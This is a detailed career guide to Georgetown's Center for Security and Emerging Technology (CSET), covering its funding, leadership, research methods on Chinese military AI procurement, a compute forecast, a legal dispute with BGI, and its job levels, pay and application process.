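# Working at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) as a route into AI policy

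## What CSET is and why career advisers recommend it

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) is a think tank in Georgetown University's Walsh School of Foreign Service in Washington, DC, a short distance from Congress. Its roughly 50 staff study how artificial intelligence, semiconductors and biotechnology affect national and international security, and brief the officials and congressional staff who make policy on those subjects.

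Think tanks pay researchers to study a problem, publish their findings and present them to people who can pass laws or write regulations. 80,000 Hours is a nonprofit that gives career advice to people who want to work on large global problems, now mainly AI. Its November 2025 guide, *The US AI policy landscape*, describes two less obvious ways think tanks matter. Public writing can lead politicians to take a fringe proposal seriously, and new administrations hire think-tank staff, who bring their ideas along. That hiring is much of the reason career advisers are interested in places like CSET.

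CSET is part of Georgetown University but does little ordinary academic work. Helen Toner, who now runs it, told 80,000 Hours in 2025 that it has no tenure-track academics and does not aim to publish in journals. It has a data science team and in-house translators, which few policy shops can match. In an interview CSET published when she took over, Toner said it has no house view, so its analysts can take opposite positions on contested questions.

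### Founding and purpose

CSET began in early 2019 with a $55 million grant from the foundation Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025). Georgetown University said at the time that the money would create the country's largest centre on AI and policy. The founding director, Jason Matheny, had run the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), the research organisation of the US intelligence agencies, and had co-chaired the task force that wrote the government's 2016 plan for AI research. In the launch announcement, he said that too few people were producing the analysis of AI that policymakers wanted. He also thought that technologists and policymakers can each overlook the finer points of the other's work.

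In Open Philanthropy's public account of its grant, *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*, staff said they thought US national security officials often cared too much about technological superiority and too little about accidents and arms races, which superiority does nothing to prevent. They expected demands for government action on AI to grow and wanted well-informed people on hand when that happened. They acknowledged that the subject might still be too speculative for useful advice, and that drawing attention to AI as a security matter might lead to premature regulation. The case for the grant also depended heavily on Matheny, and the foundation wrote that it "would need to reconsider" its support if he left.

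CSET was intended from the start to prepare people for government. One of the three goals Open Philanthropy recorded for it was to train staff, students, faculty and affiliates for key roles in the policy community. At the launch, Joel Hellman, the dean of the school, spoke of preparing the next generation of leaders. So an analyst who treats CSET as a stepping stone is doing what the founders hoped. Several of the founding staff had already worked in government: Dewey Murdick at the Department of Homeland Security and IARPA, William Hannas at the CIA, and Michael Sulmeyer at the Pentagon.

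### Money and headcount

The $55 million covered five years. Open Philanthropy added $8 million in January 2021 and recommended another $38.92 million over three years that August. The three grants total $101.92 million. CSET put the 2021 increase at $42 million, but also gave a total of more than $100 million, to last from 2019 to 2025.

Two annual reports name CSET's other donors. CSET (2023) thanks donors since the center's founding, while CSET's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) covers only gifts made in 2025, so comparing the lists takes some care.

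| Size of gift | 2023 list (since founding) | 2025 list (that year only) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $100 million or more | Open Philanthropy | none |
| $1 million or more | Musk Foundation, NobleReach Foundation, Hewlett Foundation | Craig Falls, Google.org |
| $200,000 to $999,999 (2023); $100,000 to $999,999 (2025) | Diller–von Furstenberg Foundation, Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, Effective Giving, Rob Granieri Fund, Rockefeller Foundation | Eric Schmidt, NobleReach Foundation, Smith Richardson Foundation, Hewlett Foundation |
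| Smaller | The Chao Family, Timothy McDonald, one anonymous donor | Apple, Forterra, Leidos, NVIDIA, Bockus Brown Family Foundation, Joel Farquhar, Richard Danzig |

Open Philanthropy supplied more than four-fifths of the donations on the 2023 list, even if every other donor gave the maximum for its band. It is missing from the 2025 list under either name. Its support may not have ended, because the list leaves out any grant from 2024 or 2026, and money from the earlier grants may have lasted into 2025. But the big grants had reached the end of their announced terms. CSET had prepared for this. Murdick, then executive director, wrote in the 2023 report that it would diversify its funding in the coming year.

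It is hard to tell how much of the gap the new donors fill. The minimum amounts for the 2025 bands add up to only about $2.4 million, whereas Open Philanthropy's grants averaged over $14 million a year from 2019 to 2025. But the top band has no upper limit, so Craig Falls and Google.org may have given far more than $1 million each. CSET also runs a membership programme for companies, foundations and individuals, and the National Science Foundation supported one of its 2025 workshops.

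The change probably means less certainty for new hires. In CSET's 2021 announcement, Murdick praised the Open Philanthropy model because it let researchers pursue the most important topics without being tied to short-term deliverables. Yearly gifts from a wider group of donors may not give researchers the same freedom or contracts of the same length. An applicant would do well to ask which funding pays for the post and when it runs out.

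The newer donors also include companies with a stake in the research. CSET studies US restrictions on selling advanced chips to China, and NVIDIA, which makes those chips, is on the 2025 list with a gift of under $15,000, too little to matter much to the budget. Google.org, the charitable arm of a leading AI developer, gave at least $1 million. CSET says it takes money only from parties who respect its intellectual independence. One would expect it to say this, so an applicant could reasonably ask current staff how that works in practice.

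CSET grew from more than 50 full-time employees in 2021 to 63 in 2023, but has since shrunk. In July 2026 its *Our Team* page listed 56 people, of whom seven were non-resident or affiliates, leaving 49. The drop may reflect tighter funding or people leaving for other jobs, and the counts aren't enough to tell which. More important for a beginner, only one of the 49 held the entry-level title of Research Analyst, while eight were Senior Research Analysts.

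### Leadership and current priorities

Matheny left in 2021 and Murdick, who had led the data science work, took over. Open Philanthropy's warning about Matheny's departure was not borne out, at least at first, since Murdick was already director when CSET announced the enlarged grant. Toner replaced Murdick on 2 September 2025, initially as interim executive director, according to CSET. The staff page from July 2026 and her Georgetown University profile, *Helen Toner*, both list her as Executive Director, without "interim".

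Toner used the handover for a strategic review, alongside a new director of analysis, Cara LaPointe. In the 2025 annual report she gives four priorities for 2026:

- more analysis of the American and Chinese technology sectors
- continued work on how the US can responsibly adopt AI for national security
- Project ATLAS, which will use language models to map scientific research around the world
- a larger effort on the security and governance of the most advanced AI

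Only the last item is directly about catastrophic risk from AI, which may be the main concern of readers who come to CSET through 80,000 Hours. CSET has begun to work on this risk, and in summer 2025 it held a closed workshop on AI systems that automate AI research, where experts who disagreed strongly tried to work out exactly where they differed. But most of the teams work on subjects such as Chinese military purchasing, the technology workforce and biotechnology, and a new analyst would more likely work on one of those.

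### How 80,000 Hours has presented CSET

Within months of CSET's launch, 80,000 Hours published a long podcast interview with Helen Toner, then CSET's director of strategy (Wiblin and Harris, 2019, *Helen Toner on the new 30-person research group in DC*). The episode covered why CSET was founded and what jobs were open there, and the notes linked to its vacancies. The host, Robert Wiblin, said that Toner had advanced "incredibly quickly" and that he wanted to learn how.

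Toner's career is an awkward model for a new analyst. She studied chemical engineering and languages in Melbourne, worked as a senior research analyst at Open Philanthropy, and spent nine months in Beijing studying Chinese AI as an affiliate of Oxford's Center for the Governance of AI. She then helped found CSET, which Open Philanthropy funded. Since then she has taken a master's degree in security studies at Georgetown, sat on the board of OpenAI, run CSET's grants for technical research, and risen to the top of the organisation. None of the posts in her published biographies is in government. Her career is good evidence that a person can gain influence at CSET, but a reader can learn very little from it about what happens to someone who joins in a junior role and hopes to leave for a federal agency.

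Written advice has always treated CSET as one option among several. 80,000 Hours' *Working in US AI policy* (2019, revised July 2023) lists CSET first among eight US think tanks. It also ranks seven early routes into the field, but warns that the order is highly uncertain. Work at a Washington think tank comes fourth, after a job at a leading AI company, a government fellowship and a postgraduate course, and CSET is one of four examples given. The advisers call these jobs "usually very competitive". When 80,000 Hours first announced the article, it said the advice was based on conversations with officials, federal employees and congressional staffers, among others. The advice is therefore informed opinion from insiders, and 80,000 Hours did not track where people ended up.

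In November 2025 the nonprofit replaced the article with the guide to the policy landscape, which recommends CSET's reports and its database of AI governance documents as further reading. The same month it released a second podcast with Toner. Wiblin introduced CSET as "one of the most, possibly the most, influential think tanks" on AI and security, and the episode notes mentioned that it was hiring. 80,000 Hours' current career review, *AI policy in the US government*, mentions CSET only once, as a place where graduates of an AI governance course have gone to work, and refers readers to the 80,000 Hours job board for openings.

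Across these pieces the advisers make three separate claims, and the evidence for them differs a good deal.

The best case for CSET's direct influence is export controls, the rules that require a government licence to sell certain goods abroad. Wiblin credited CSET with being one of the groups whose analysis led to US controls on chips and chipmaking machines for China. Toner made a narrower claim to 80,000 Hours. In 2019 CSET researchers studied what AI progress depends on, including talent, data and computing power. They found that the supply chain for computing power includes a few products that almost nobody can make, such as the lithography machines that a single Dutch company builds. She argued that if China cannot buy such a machine elsewhere, a control on it slows China's chip industry and keeps China dependent on American chips. The US did restrict that equipment, though Toner thought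 officials had not applied the controls with much rigour. She distinguished them from the later, more contested controls on chips themselves, which were not the focus of CSET's research.

So even the strongest example involves shared credit and a result that officials partly let lapse. As a measure of its own influence, CSET also counted more than 600 "engagements with decision-makers" in 2023, but about half of these (over 300) were media interviews or quotes. The rest were over 300 briefings and eight testimonies.

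The advisers themselves do not promise much impact. 80,000 Hours calls the impact of think tanks "lumpy", meaning sometimes very high but sporadic and hard to predict, because the researchers are removed from the people who make decisions. It quotes Andrew Selee, a former executive of the Wilson Center, who thought that most think tanks "would probably fail most of the time" if judged on getting policy implemented. A junior analyst, who chooses few of the topics and gives few of the briefings, should presumably expect to have less impact than average.

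**Career capital** means the skills, contacts, credentials and reputation that make later jobs easier to get, and 80,000 Hours regards it as the bigger benefit for someone starting out. Many junior congressional staffers come from think tanks. Some junior researchers also follow a senior colleague who is appointed to a new administration, which is one reason to consider an institute's staff as well as its name. The current review describes junior think-tank jobs as particularly good preparation for Congress or the executive branch, since they let a person publish, gain expertise and meet people in Washington. It advises against starting in a low-level civil service job because promotion from there takes so long.

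Going straight to Congress may be even better preparation for someone who can get a good job there and tolerate the hours. The advisers think three years as a congressional staffer often signals deeper practical knowledge of policy than three years at a think tank.

A think-tank job lets a person find out whether they like policy work before committing to it, but it is an imperfect test for government work. The same guide describes think-tank work as long research projects and translating technical subjects into recommendations. It describes congressional work as unpredictable, with several urgent issues at once and weeks that often exceed 60 hours. A person could enjoy one and dislike the other.

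The advisers warn that most federal jobs require US citizenship and many require a security clearance, which can take a year or more. Many think tanks hire foreign nationals, so a non-citizen might get a job at CSET and then be ineligible for most federal jobs. The advisers also warn that work that associates a person with one political party can rule out jobs under the other. 80,000 Hours suggests that people who expect the key decisions on AI within three to five years should move to AI-focused jobs sooner and spend less time on general preparation. In its 2023 article, 80,000 Hours expected the median person in AI policy to have little social impact, but recommended the path because a few might have a great deal. It also preferred a policy job at a top AI company to an equally senior one in Washington.

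Wiblin disclosed in the 2019 episode that CSET's biggest donor also supported 80,000 Hours, and a footnote to the policy article names Open Philanthropy as 80,000 Hours' largest funder. The article also acknowledges comments from Toner, from Ben Buchanan, a founding fellow of CSET, and from Luke Muehlhauser, who investigated the CSET grants for Open Philanthropy. 80,000 Hours was open about these ties, and the foundation may have backed both organisations for the same good reasons. Still, its praise of CSET is not independent confirmation of the funder's judgment. The most useful advice from 80,000 Hours on this point may be to talk to people who have worked in or near CSET before taking a job there.

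## How a data-driven CSET study is made

Many questions that interest officials have no direct answer in public records. For example, nobody outside the Chinese government knows how heavily the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, relies on private companies for AI. So CSET's researchers look for a stand-in, something they can count that should rise and fall with what they want to measure. In this case, they counted contract awards published by the PLA.

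Once they have a stand-in, the staff collect the records, clean them, decide which ones belong in the study and analyse those. Colleagues and outside experts criticise the draft, and a fact-checker goes through it before CSET publishes it. The authors, usually the more senior ones, then brief officials and congressional staff.

The contract study's credits give a fair idea of who does what. McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025) wrote *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* as a senior research analyst, a research fellow and a data scientist. They thank two people for research contributions, three outside reviewers (one anonymous), and colleagues for help with translation, fact-checking, editing and graphics. Broadly, the subject teams choose the question, interpret the documents and write the policy advice, while the data team builds the dataset and runs the classification.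 The brief does not specify who did each step, and on a small project the same person may do several.

### The raw material

CSET's main sources include scientific papers, patents, job postings and procurement notices. Papers show who is researching a subject and with whom. Patents show what companies and universities think is worth protecting, though some organisations also file them to win subsidies or impress investors. Job postings show where employers want particular skills, and CSET has used them to identify the Chinese provinces of Jiangsu and Guangdong as centres of AI research. Procurement notices show what a government is buying and from whom.

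The fifth kind is Chinese documents translated by CSET, which publishes many of the translations for anyone to use. For example, it has translated a list of 67 technologies that the Chinese government chose in 2025 as its top priorities for commercialisation. A data analyst can count how often a term appears in Chinese documents, but only someone who reads Chinese would notice that the term means something different in a military tender.

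Some of the data goes into the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), CSET's public collection of datasets and interactive tools. One ETO tool covers the supply chain for advanced chips, and another collects laws and policies on AI.

The Map of Science is the ETO tool for seeing what researchers around the world are working on. CSET merges several databases of scholarly papers, removes the duplicates and records which papers cite which. An algorithm then sorts the papers into tens of thousands of clusters, whose members cite each other much more than they cite papers elsewhere. For each cluster, a user can see how fast it is growing and which countries and institutions produce most of the work. Nobody has to define the subjects in advance, which helps with fields too new to have a settled name. But the method needs good citation records, which are patchier for journals published in Chinese.

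CSET also had to decide which papers count as AI. Keyword lists go out of date quickly, and experts disagree about the boundaries. *Identifying the Development and Application of Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Text* (Dunham, Melot and Murdick, 2020) instead uses the subject tags that scientists choose when they post papers on the preprint server arXiv, such as machine learning, computer vision and robotics. The CSET team trained a classifier to predict those tags from a paper's text, then ran it on much larger databases whose papers have no such tags.

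On test papers, about 83 of every 100 papers the classifier marked as AI had one of the tags (a precision of 0.83), and it found about 85 of every 100 papers that had one (a recall of 0.85). That is good enough for many purposes, but for comparing countries, the average error matters less than whether the error is the same for each country. If the classifier missed a larger share of Chinese papers than of American ones, the comparison would understate China's AI research.

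If the language models in Project ATLAS sort papers by topic, they could classify a paper whose citations are missing from the databases. They would also introduce new errors, because a language model can misclassify a paper for reasons that are harder to trace than a missing citation.

### A worked example: who sells AI to the PLA

For more than a decade, Chinese leaders have tried to get civilian companies and universities to help modernise the military, a policy they call military-civil fusion. American officials want to know if it is working. In 2021, CSET found that the policy was helping the PLA buy commercial technology from private companies. McFaul and colleagues studied the question again using 2,857 award notices from January 2023 to December 2024. They believe this is the largest such dataset in any public study.

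To find the notices, the team searched for Chinese keywords such as "neural network" and "unmanned". They then checked the project titles against a list of words that suggested AI and a list of words that suggested something else, such as "hospital" or "canteen". Separately, they used an OpenAI language model, GPT-4.1 mini, to classify each notice according to a written definition of "AI-related". If the two methods gave the same result, the team accepted it. Otherwise, a person decided.

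The definition is broad. It includes any collection or processing of data, as well as hardware that "may incorporate" AI, and the list of AI words includes "data", "software" and "server". Many of the contracts may therefore be for things most readers wouldn't call AI. The drone maker JOUAV won 12 of the contracts, mostly for drones and related equipment.

The model also extracted the winner, the price and the competing bids from each notice. Staff checked a sample by hand, but the brief gives no error rate. The team found 1,747 winners, 439 of which had won at least twice. They looked up those 439 on company websites and in business registers, and credited subsidiaries' contracts to their parent organisations. This left 338 organisations with two or more contracts. A beginner on a project like this would probably spend a lot of time on such look-ups.

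The authors sorted the 338 into three categories:

| Category | Rule | Organisations | Contracts | Disclosed value | Average contract |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| State-owned enterprises | Say they are state-owned or overseen by a state-owned company | 40 | about 410 | $242.9 million | $747,340 |
| Research institutions | Universities and laboratories outside the state-owned companies | 55 | 423 | $43.4 million | $161,438 |
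| Nontraditional vendors | Companies that do not report state ownership | 243 | 764 | $100.8 million | $170,048 |

(The brief's text does not give the number of state-owned enterprises or of their contracts; both follow from its other figures.)

The authors conclude that the established defence suppliers still lead, since state-owned companies and research institutions tied to the military took 11 of the top 15 places. But they also find that newer companies play a "consequential role", because nontraditional vendors won more contracts than either of the other two groups and two-thirds of those vendors were founded after 2010.

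Nontraditional vendors won nearly half of the contracts in the table but only about a quarter of the disclosed money, so their role looks smaller when measured by money. State-owned companies took over 60% of the disclosed money. The table leaves out the 1,222 organisations that won just one contract, because they were not classified. These organisations account for more than two-fifths of all the contracts, so including them could considerably raise or lower the nontraditional vendors' share.

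The nontraditional vendor category is also a rather loose proxy for independence from the state, because it relies on what companies say about themselves. The researchers acknowledge that many of these firms almost certainly have informal or hidden state ties. The most successful, iFlytek Digital, used to be a subsidiary of iFlytek, an AI company that has been under US trade restrictions since 2019, and iFlytek executives were among its owners after the two separated. Another, the drone maker Sichuan Tengden, has received large investments from two regional governments.

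I would put less weight still on the bidding figures.

The three groups won between 61% and 63% of the contracts they bid for, and the authors think this challenges the idea that state-owned companies face little competition. But each notice lists at most three bidders, and the comparison covers only organisations that had won at least twice, so it leaves out firms that bid repeatedly and never won.

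The paper stresses that the vast majority of the nontraditional vendors and research institutions are not under US sanctions. Restrictions on the well-known defence companies may therefore miss a growing share of the PLA's suppliers. The paper recommends that the US assess the risk case by case, and warns that a blanket ban on working with Chinese universities could damage American science. In press comments that CSET republished, Bresnick said of the debate in Washington: "There's a lot of momentum toward the sledgehammer approach because it's easy."

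Public notices do not cover what the PLA buys in secret, and the authors do not claim that their sample is representative. The disclosed contracts total $535.5 million over two years, while China's military spending is several hundred billion dollars a year. An award notice also does not show whether the product worked or any unit used it.

Even a reviewed and fact-checked study can contain errors. The brief reports that award notices rose by 16% between the last eight months of 2023 and the same months of 2024, but its counts, 1,039 and 1,249, give a rise of 20%. The error doesn't affect the conclusions, but it is a reason to redo the arithmetic before quoting a CSET figure in a briefing.

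### What the PLA asked for

The award notices show who won, but contain little about what the PLA wanted. For *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) collected more than 9,000 of the requests that the PLA publishes before it awards a contract, from the same two years. They used a language model to translate the requests into English and read a large subset themselves, checking the Chinese text as they went.

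The researchers found requests for systems to help commanders make decisions, to detect US ships and submarines, to counter US satellites, and to make and detect deepfakes. One request was for a system that could control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Most of the budgets were small and many deadlines were only three to six months away, so the researchers think the PLA is trying many ideas quickly and expects some to fail.

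Despite its size, the follow-up does not count requests by technique or military task, because many were too vague or covered several at once. The "emphasis" it describes on naval detection is the researchers' impression as experienced readers. Outsiders cannot easily check the work because the requests are no longer online and the paper omits references to individual documents due to their sensitivity. It invites readers to contact the researchers instead.

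The authors also found requests for chips designed by NVIDIA and AMD, and concluded that looser export controls would help the PLA. CSET repeated this argument in *The National Security Case for Limiting China’s Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* (2026). NVIDIA had given CSET money the year before, so this is some evidence that a small corporate gift does not make CSET agree with the donor.

### A forecast that can now be checked

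In January 2022 CSET published *AI and Compute* (Lohn and Musser, 2022), a forecast about computing power ("compute"). Lohn and Musser began with OpenAI's finding that the compute used to train the largest AI models had doubled every 3.4 months from 2012 to 2018. They argued that this growth would have to slow within two or three years and might already be slowing.

Their main argument was about cost. They measured training in petaFLOPS-days. One petaFLOPS-day is the work a computer does in a day at a thousand trillion operations a second, and it cost about $450 at Google's prices. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, needed about 3,600 petaFLOPS-days, or roughly $1.65 million at those prices. If the trend continued, training the largest model would cost more than $450 million by the end of 2021 and more than the annual output of the US economy by June 2026. Even if the compute available for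 a dollar doubled every two years, the cost would pass US output by May 2027, only 11 months later.

They also expected chips to run short. They estimated that 35 million AI chips reached data centres each year, and calculated that by December 2025 the trend would require a single model to use all the world's data-centre chips for three years. Finally, the largest models no longer fitted on one chip. Megatron-Turing, a 2021 model, ran on 4,480 chips, with each copy spread over 280. The more chips a model needs, the more time is spent passing results between them.

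Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI, estimates in *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, that training compute for leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. The old trend amounted to almost twelvefold growth a year, so Lohn and Musser were right that it would break. The largest training run Epoch AI lists, for Grok 4, used about 5.8 million petaFLOPS-days. On the old trend, a training run that large would have happened in 2022.

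But fivefold growth is still extremely fast, and a policymaker who took the forecast to mean that the race for compute was nearly over would have been badly mistaken. Epoch AI puts the total increase since 2020 at about 10,000-fold. These figures are estimates, because companies disclose little about their training runs, but they would have to be very wrong to change the conclusion.

Lohn and Musser showed that the old rate would soon lead to absurd results. This is a sound way to prove that a trend must end, but it reveals very little about the rate that will follow. Prices also fell faster than they allowed for. The performance a dollar buys has doubled every 1.7 years since 2023, compared with every two years in their most optimistic case. Supply grew too, with the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter rising about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.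 Companies also spent much more, which Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* identifies as the main source of growth since 2010.

Based on this forecast, Lohn and Musser recommended that the government put more effort into attracting and training researchers, and less into outspending rivals on compute. CSET went on to use a survey of more than 400 AI researchers to question whether compute was the main bottleneck, as it explained in a later article, and its *Summary of Scaling AI* said that demand for the largest models seemed to be slowing. That last judgement is hard to reconcile with the spending since then. The advice on talent may still be good, and Epoch AI's figures measure only compute, so they cannot settle how much of AI's progress came from better algorithms.

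A slowdown could still come from the supply of chips. Epoch AI notes that the top companies have grown faster than the world's total supply by taking a larger share of it, which they cannot do indefinitely. Lohn and Musser put their calculations online, so anyone can use them to update the forecast.

### Missing records and legal threats

In research on China, the government being studied also controls many of the records. The PLA's requests have already disappeared from the web, and the contract study lacks some notices from the first four months of 2023. Puglisi (2024) said in *Testimony before the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party* that China has also restricted the sharing of its academic papers and access to its genomic data. If the PLA published fewer notices, a count of them would fall even if its purchases were rising. CSET's own publications might encourage further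 restrictions, since they show Chinese officials what foreigners can learn from the records.

The companies that CSET writes about can also object. Anna Puglisi, a former US National Counterintelligence Officer for East Asia, was a senior fellow at CSET. In May 2024, after she had left, CSET published her report on BGI, a Chinese genomics company. She argued that BGI had taken on the role in biotechnology that Huawei plays in telecommunications, with help from state subsidies and a protected home market. She found that most shareholders of BGI and of MGI, a related company, had direct or indirect ties to the Chinese Communist Party.

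In June, lawyers for BGI accused her of defamation and demanded that she and CSET retract the report. MGI sent a letter in July. BGI said she had misread its accounts, according to National Review's *Ex-Georgetown Researcher Claims School Has Withheld Support amid Chinese Biotech Firm’s Threats* (2024). It said it is a private company held by its founders, and compared Chinese state investment in it to an American pension fund buying shares. The Pentagon lists BGI as a Chinese military company.

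The quarrel is partly about how to classify companies, which was also a problem in the contract study. Under the rule that McFaul and colleagues later used, a company would count as a nontraditional vendor if it described itself the way BGI does. Puglisi looked beyond such descriptions to investors and managers. This gives a fuller picture but requires more judgement, which gives a company's lawyers more to attack.

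Puglisi told Congress that Georgetown had promised her support and then "refused to indemnify" her, meaning it would not agree to pay for her defence. Murdick, who was still running CSET, replied that CSET and Georgetown fully supported the report and would defend it and its authors if the letters led to legal action. He said Puglisi had chosen to hire her own lawyer and had declined a standing offer to be represented by the university's lawyers.

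Both accounts may be accurate. As National Review pointed out, a researcher who asks for indemnity may want the university to pay for her own lawyer, because the university's interests can differ from hers. Murdick offered to have Georgetown's lawyers represent her, which is useful protection but doesn't give her a separate lawyer. Neither company had sued when she testified in September 2024.

Puglisi also criticised CSET's review process. She said that five peer reviewers and a fact-checker had passed the report, but that colleagues opposed it fiercely and called some of its points a "dog-whistle". They also asked her to remove criticism of Western financial databases, which other CSET studies use. Murdick answered that reviews at CSET are difficult and that such work needs them. Outsiders can't tell whether the reviewers were protecting the quality of the report or their own methods, but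 her point about the databases deserves an answer on its merits. BGI later cited the internal criticism in its attack on the report.

Anyone joining CSET to write about Chinese companies should ask the university to put its legal protection in writing, including who chooses the lawyer and whether the protection continues after they leave.

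## The jobs at CSET and how to get one

CSET hires researchers at several levels, from Georgetown students to senior fellows with long careers in government or industry. It doesn't advertise every job every year, so some of the details below are more than a year old. Most come from CSET's own notices, but those for the Senior Research Analyst come from a Georgetown notice on the job board Naylor. That notice gives the university's whole pay band, which is probably wider than the range CSET has in mind.

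| Job | Main duties | Minimum education and experience | Technical skills | Latest advertised pay | Date of notice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Student research assistant | Support for one project | Current Georgetown master's student | Depend on the project | Not stated | Autumn 2026 |
| Research Analyst | Literature reviews, interviews, data analysis, co-writing | Bachelor's degree and 2 years in research and policy analysis | Spreadsheets; some familiarity with a statistical tool such as R, Python or Stata | $72,000–$80,000 | June 2026 |
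| Data Research Analyst | Quantitative projects, charts, code reviews, writing | Bachelor's degree and 3–5 years of relevant work, including 2 of quantitative analysis | 1 year of SQL, Python and data visualisation | $75,000–$90,000 | Summer 2025 |
| Senior Research Analyst | Designing projects, writing with little supervision, coaching | Bachelor's degree and 5 years, or master's and 2 years; three published papers | As for Research Analyst | $66,783–$126,720 (university band) | June 2025 |
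| Research Fellow | Leading projects, briefing officials, managing analysts | Graduate degree and 3 years in research and policy analysis | Interpreting data and technical AI research | $100,000–$130,000 | Autumn 2026 |
| Senior Fellow | As for Research Fellow, with more mentoring | Graduate degree and 5 years in senior public service or 10 in the private sector | As for Research Fellow | $160,000–$190,000 | Autumn 2026 |

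The figures for both kinds of fellow come from CSET's search for someone to lead its new work on frontier AI (the most advanced general-purpose systems). Other fellow posts differ a little. For an undated post on national security uses of AI, CSET accepted five years' professional experience in place of a graduate degree and offered at most $120,000. For a cybersecurity post, CSET also listed proficiency in Python or a similar language.

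### How the work differs

A Research Analyst reports to the head of a research area and does much of the reading, interviewing and data work for that area's projects. Analysts also attend events around Washington and summarise them for colleagues. The job suits someone with a background in policy, politics or a particular region who can follow a technical paper and use a spreadsheet. They don't need to be strong programmers, since the data team guides the harder analysis.

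Analysts also help with grant proposals and reports to funders, a duty that the 2025 notice for senior analysts did not include. According to CSET's *National Security Applications of AI Research Lead*, from September 2026, the research lead will also join meetings with current and prospective funders. Now that CSET relies on a wider group of donors, new researchers should probably expect to spend some time on fundraising.

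A Data Research Analyst belongs to the data team and reports to its deputy director, but works closely with particular research areas. They find and judge data sources, choose the methods, check colleagues' code and help write up the results. CSET counts coursework as well as paid work towards the required experience with Python and SQL, a language for querying databases. A social scientist who codes a lot would fit well, as would a programmer who likes explaining results to people who don't code. CSET has separate data scientists and software engineers, so someone who mainly wants to build tools would be better suited to those jobs.

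Fellows propose projects, edit other people's drafts, manage analysts, brief officials and talk to the press. The Frontier AI lead must interpret technical research, but needs deep expertise in only one of four subjects: the debates over AI safety and governance, building or testing large models, computing needs, or Chinese AI. In an older notice, CSET said Research Fellows were generally less than ten years out of graduate school.

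To move up to Senior Research Analyst, you must already have published three papers comparable to a CSET brief. Few people outside think tanks have done that, so the entry-level job is partly a way to publish them. CSET says on its page about working life that its analysts are often first authors, but in its 2026 job notice it promised only co-writing under supervision. A senior analyst was first author on the study of Chinese military contracts, so a newcomer may have to wait to be first author.

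CSET has promoted at least one Research Analyst. Its page on working life features Mina Narayanan in that role, and by July 2026 CSET listed her as a Senior Research Analyst. One case doesn't show how common promotion is or how long it takes.

How much promotion raises pay is also uncertain. CSET's range for the Research Analyst job fell near the middle of the university's band, so a reasonable guess for senior analysts is the middle of their band, just under $97,000. Georgetown's notice on Naylor for a Senior Data Research Analyst gave a band starting at $103,723, well above the $90,000 that CSET gives as the usual maximum for the job below. CSET's two advertised pay ranges for fellows are the same as in November 2023, though prices have risen since.

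### Who can apply

CSET won't hire anyone who needs Georgetown to sponsor a work visa. That rules out the H-1B, the usual visa for foreign graduates in skilled jobs. CSET doesn't require citizenship, so permanent residents can apply, but most federal jobs would be closed to them afterwards. A foreign graduate with temporary permission to work may also qualify, but would need another way to stay once it ran out. It would be sensible to check with CSET before applying on that basis.

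CSET also pays nothing towards relocation, so a new analyst on $72,000 would have to cover the move to Washington, an expensive city. Staff split their time between home and the office near Union Station. In 2025 CSET expected data analysts to come in at least two or three days a week. In its 2026 analyst notice, CSET says only that the job is hybrid and that Georgetown regularly reviews such arrangements. Some staff work remotely, but everyone must spend one full week a year in the office.

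### The application, step by step

An applicant should choose a research area first, because the letter and the writing sample both depend on it. In June 2026 CSET wanted Research Analysts for three areas:

- frontier AI, including Chinese efforts, AI agents and the computing power that advanced systems need
- applications, meaning how the US and its allies can use AI for national security, and Chinese AI development as it bears on security
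- cybersecurity and AI, including how AI systems fail and how they might spread disinformation

CSET said it might also hire for other areas, and asked applicants to mention any that interested them. For the senior analyst job, it warned that applications not tailored to a research area "will not be considered". It didn't give Research Analyst applicants this warning, but it did ask which area they wanted to support. A letter about the importance of AI in general wouldn't answer that question, and a letter naming every area would be little better.

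Research Analyst applicants must also explain in their cover letter why they want the job and what academic or professional experience qualifies them for it. Data applicants must explain which area they are best placed to support. Candidates for Frontier AI lead must pick a recent development in advanced AI and explain why it matters for policy. In 2023, CSET asked fellowship applicants how they would plan their first six months of research. Junior applicants might find it useful to draft answers to those last two questions as well, since they are close to what the work involves.

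The writing sample must be at least two pages long and can be a class paper. Candidates for Frontier AI lead must send two samples. For data and fellow jobs, CSET prefers policy research that the applicant wrote alone. CSET wants analysts who can explain findings to people outside the field, so a short, clear policy paper is probably better than a chapter from a technical thesis. If the only good sample has several authors, the applicant could say which parts they wrote.

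Applicants for data jobs also need a coding sample, which can be a link to recent public code on a site such as GitHub. People whose best code belongs to their employer will have to write something new, ideally before a job is posted. A small project that cleans a public dataset and answers a policy question would show more of what the job requires than a set of programming exercises.

CSET asks Research Analyst candidates to upload everything as a single PDF or Word file to Workday, Georgetown's application system. Applications may be open for less than four weeks, as they were for CSET's *Research Analyst* (2026), which was posted on 10 June with a deadline of 6 July. Georgetown doesn't keep documents for future openings, so candidates have to submit them again each time they apply. CSET's careers page has recordings of two information sessions, one for analysts and one for fellows. Both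 date from 2022, so the details of the process may be more out of date than the advice on the work.

The minimum experience was two years in CSET's notice but three in Georgetown University's version of the same advertisement, *Research Analyst, Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET)*. CSET encourages people to apply even if they aren't sure they meet every requirement, so someone with two and a half years should probably apply, but could first email CSET to ask which minimum the recruiters will use.

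### An invented example

Maria is an invented candidate for the 2026 Research Analyst job. She has a bachelor's degree in economics and has worked for 28 months at a state energy regulator, where she studies how much electricity data centres will need. She chooses frontier AI because the team will study the computing needs of advanced systems.

| What CSET wanted | Maria's evidence |
| --- | --- |
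| Two years of research and policy analysis | 28 months at the regulator, with exact dates on her CV |
| Building and analysing datasets | A list of 150 proposed data centres that she compiled from permit applications |
| Familiarity with a statistical tool | Code in R that cleans the list and charts expected demand |
| Clear writing for non-experts | A four-page public memo to the regulator's commissioners, which she wrote alone |
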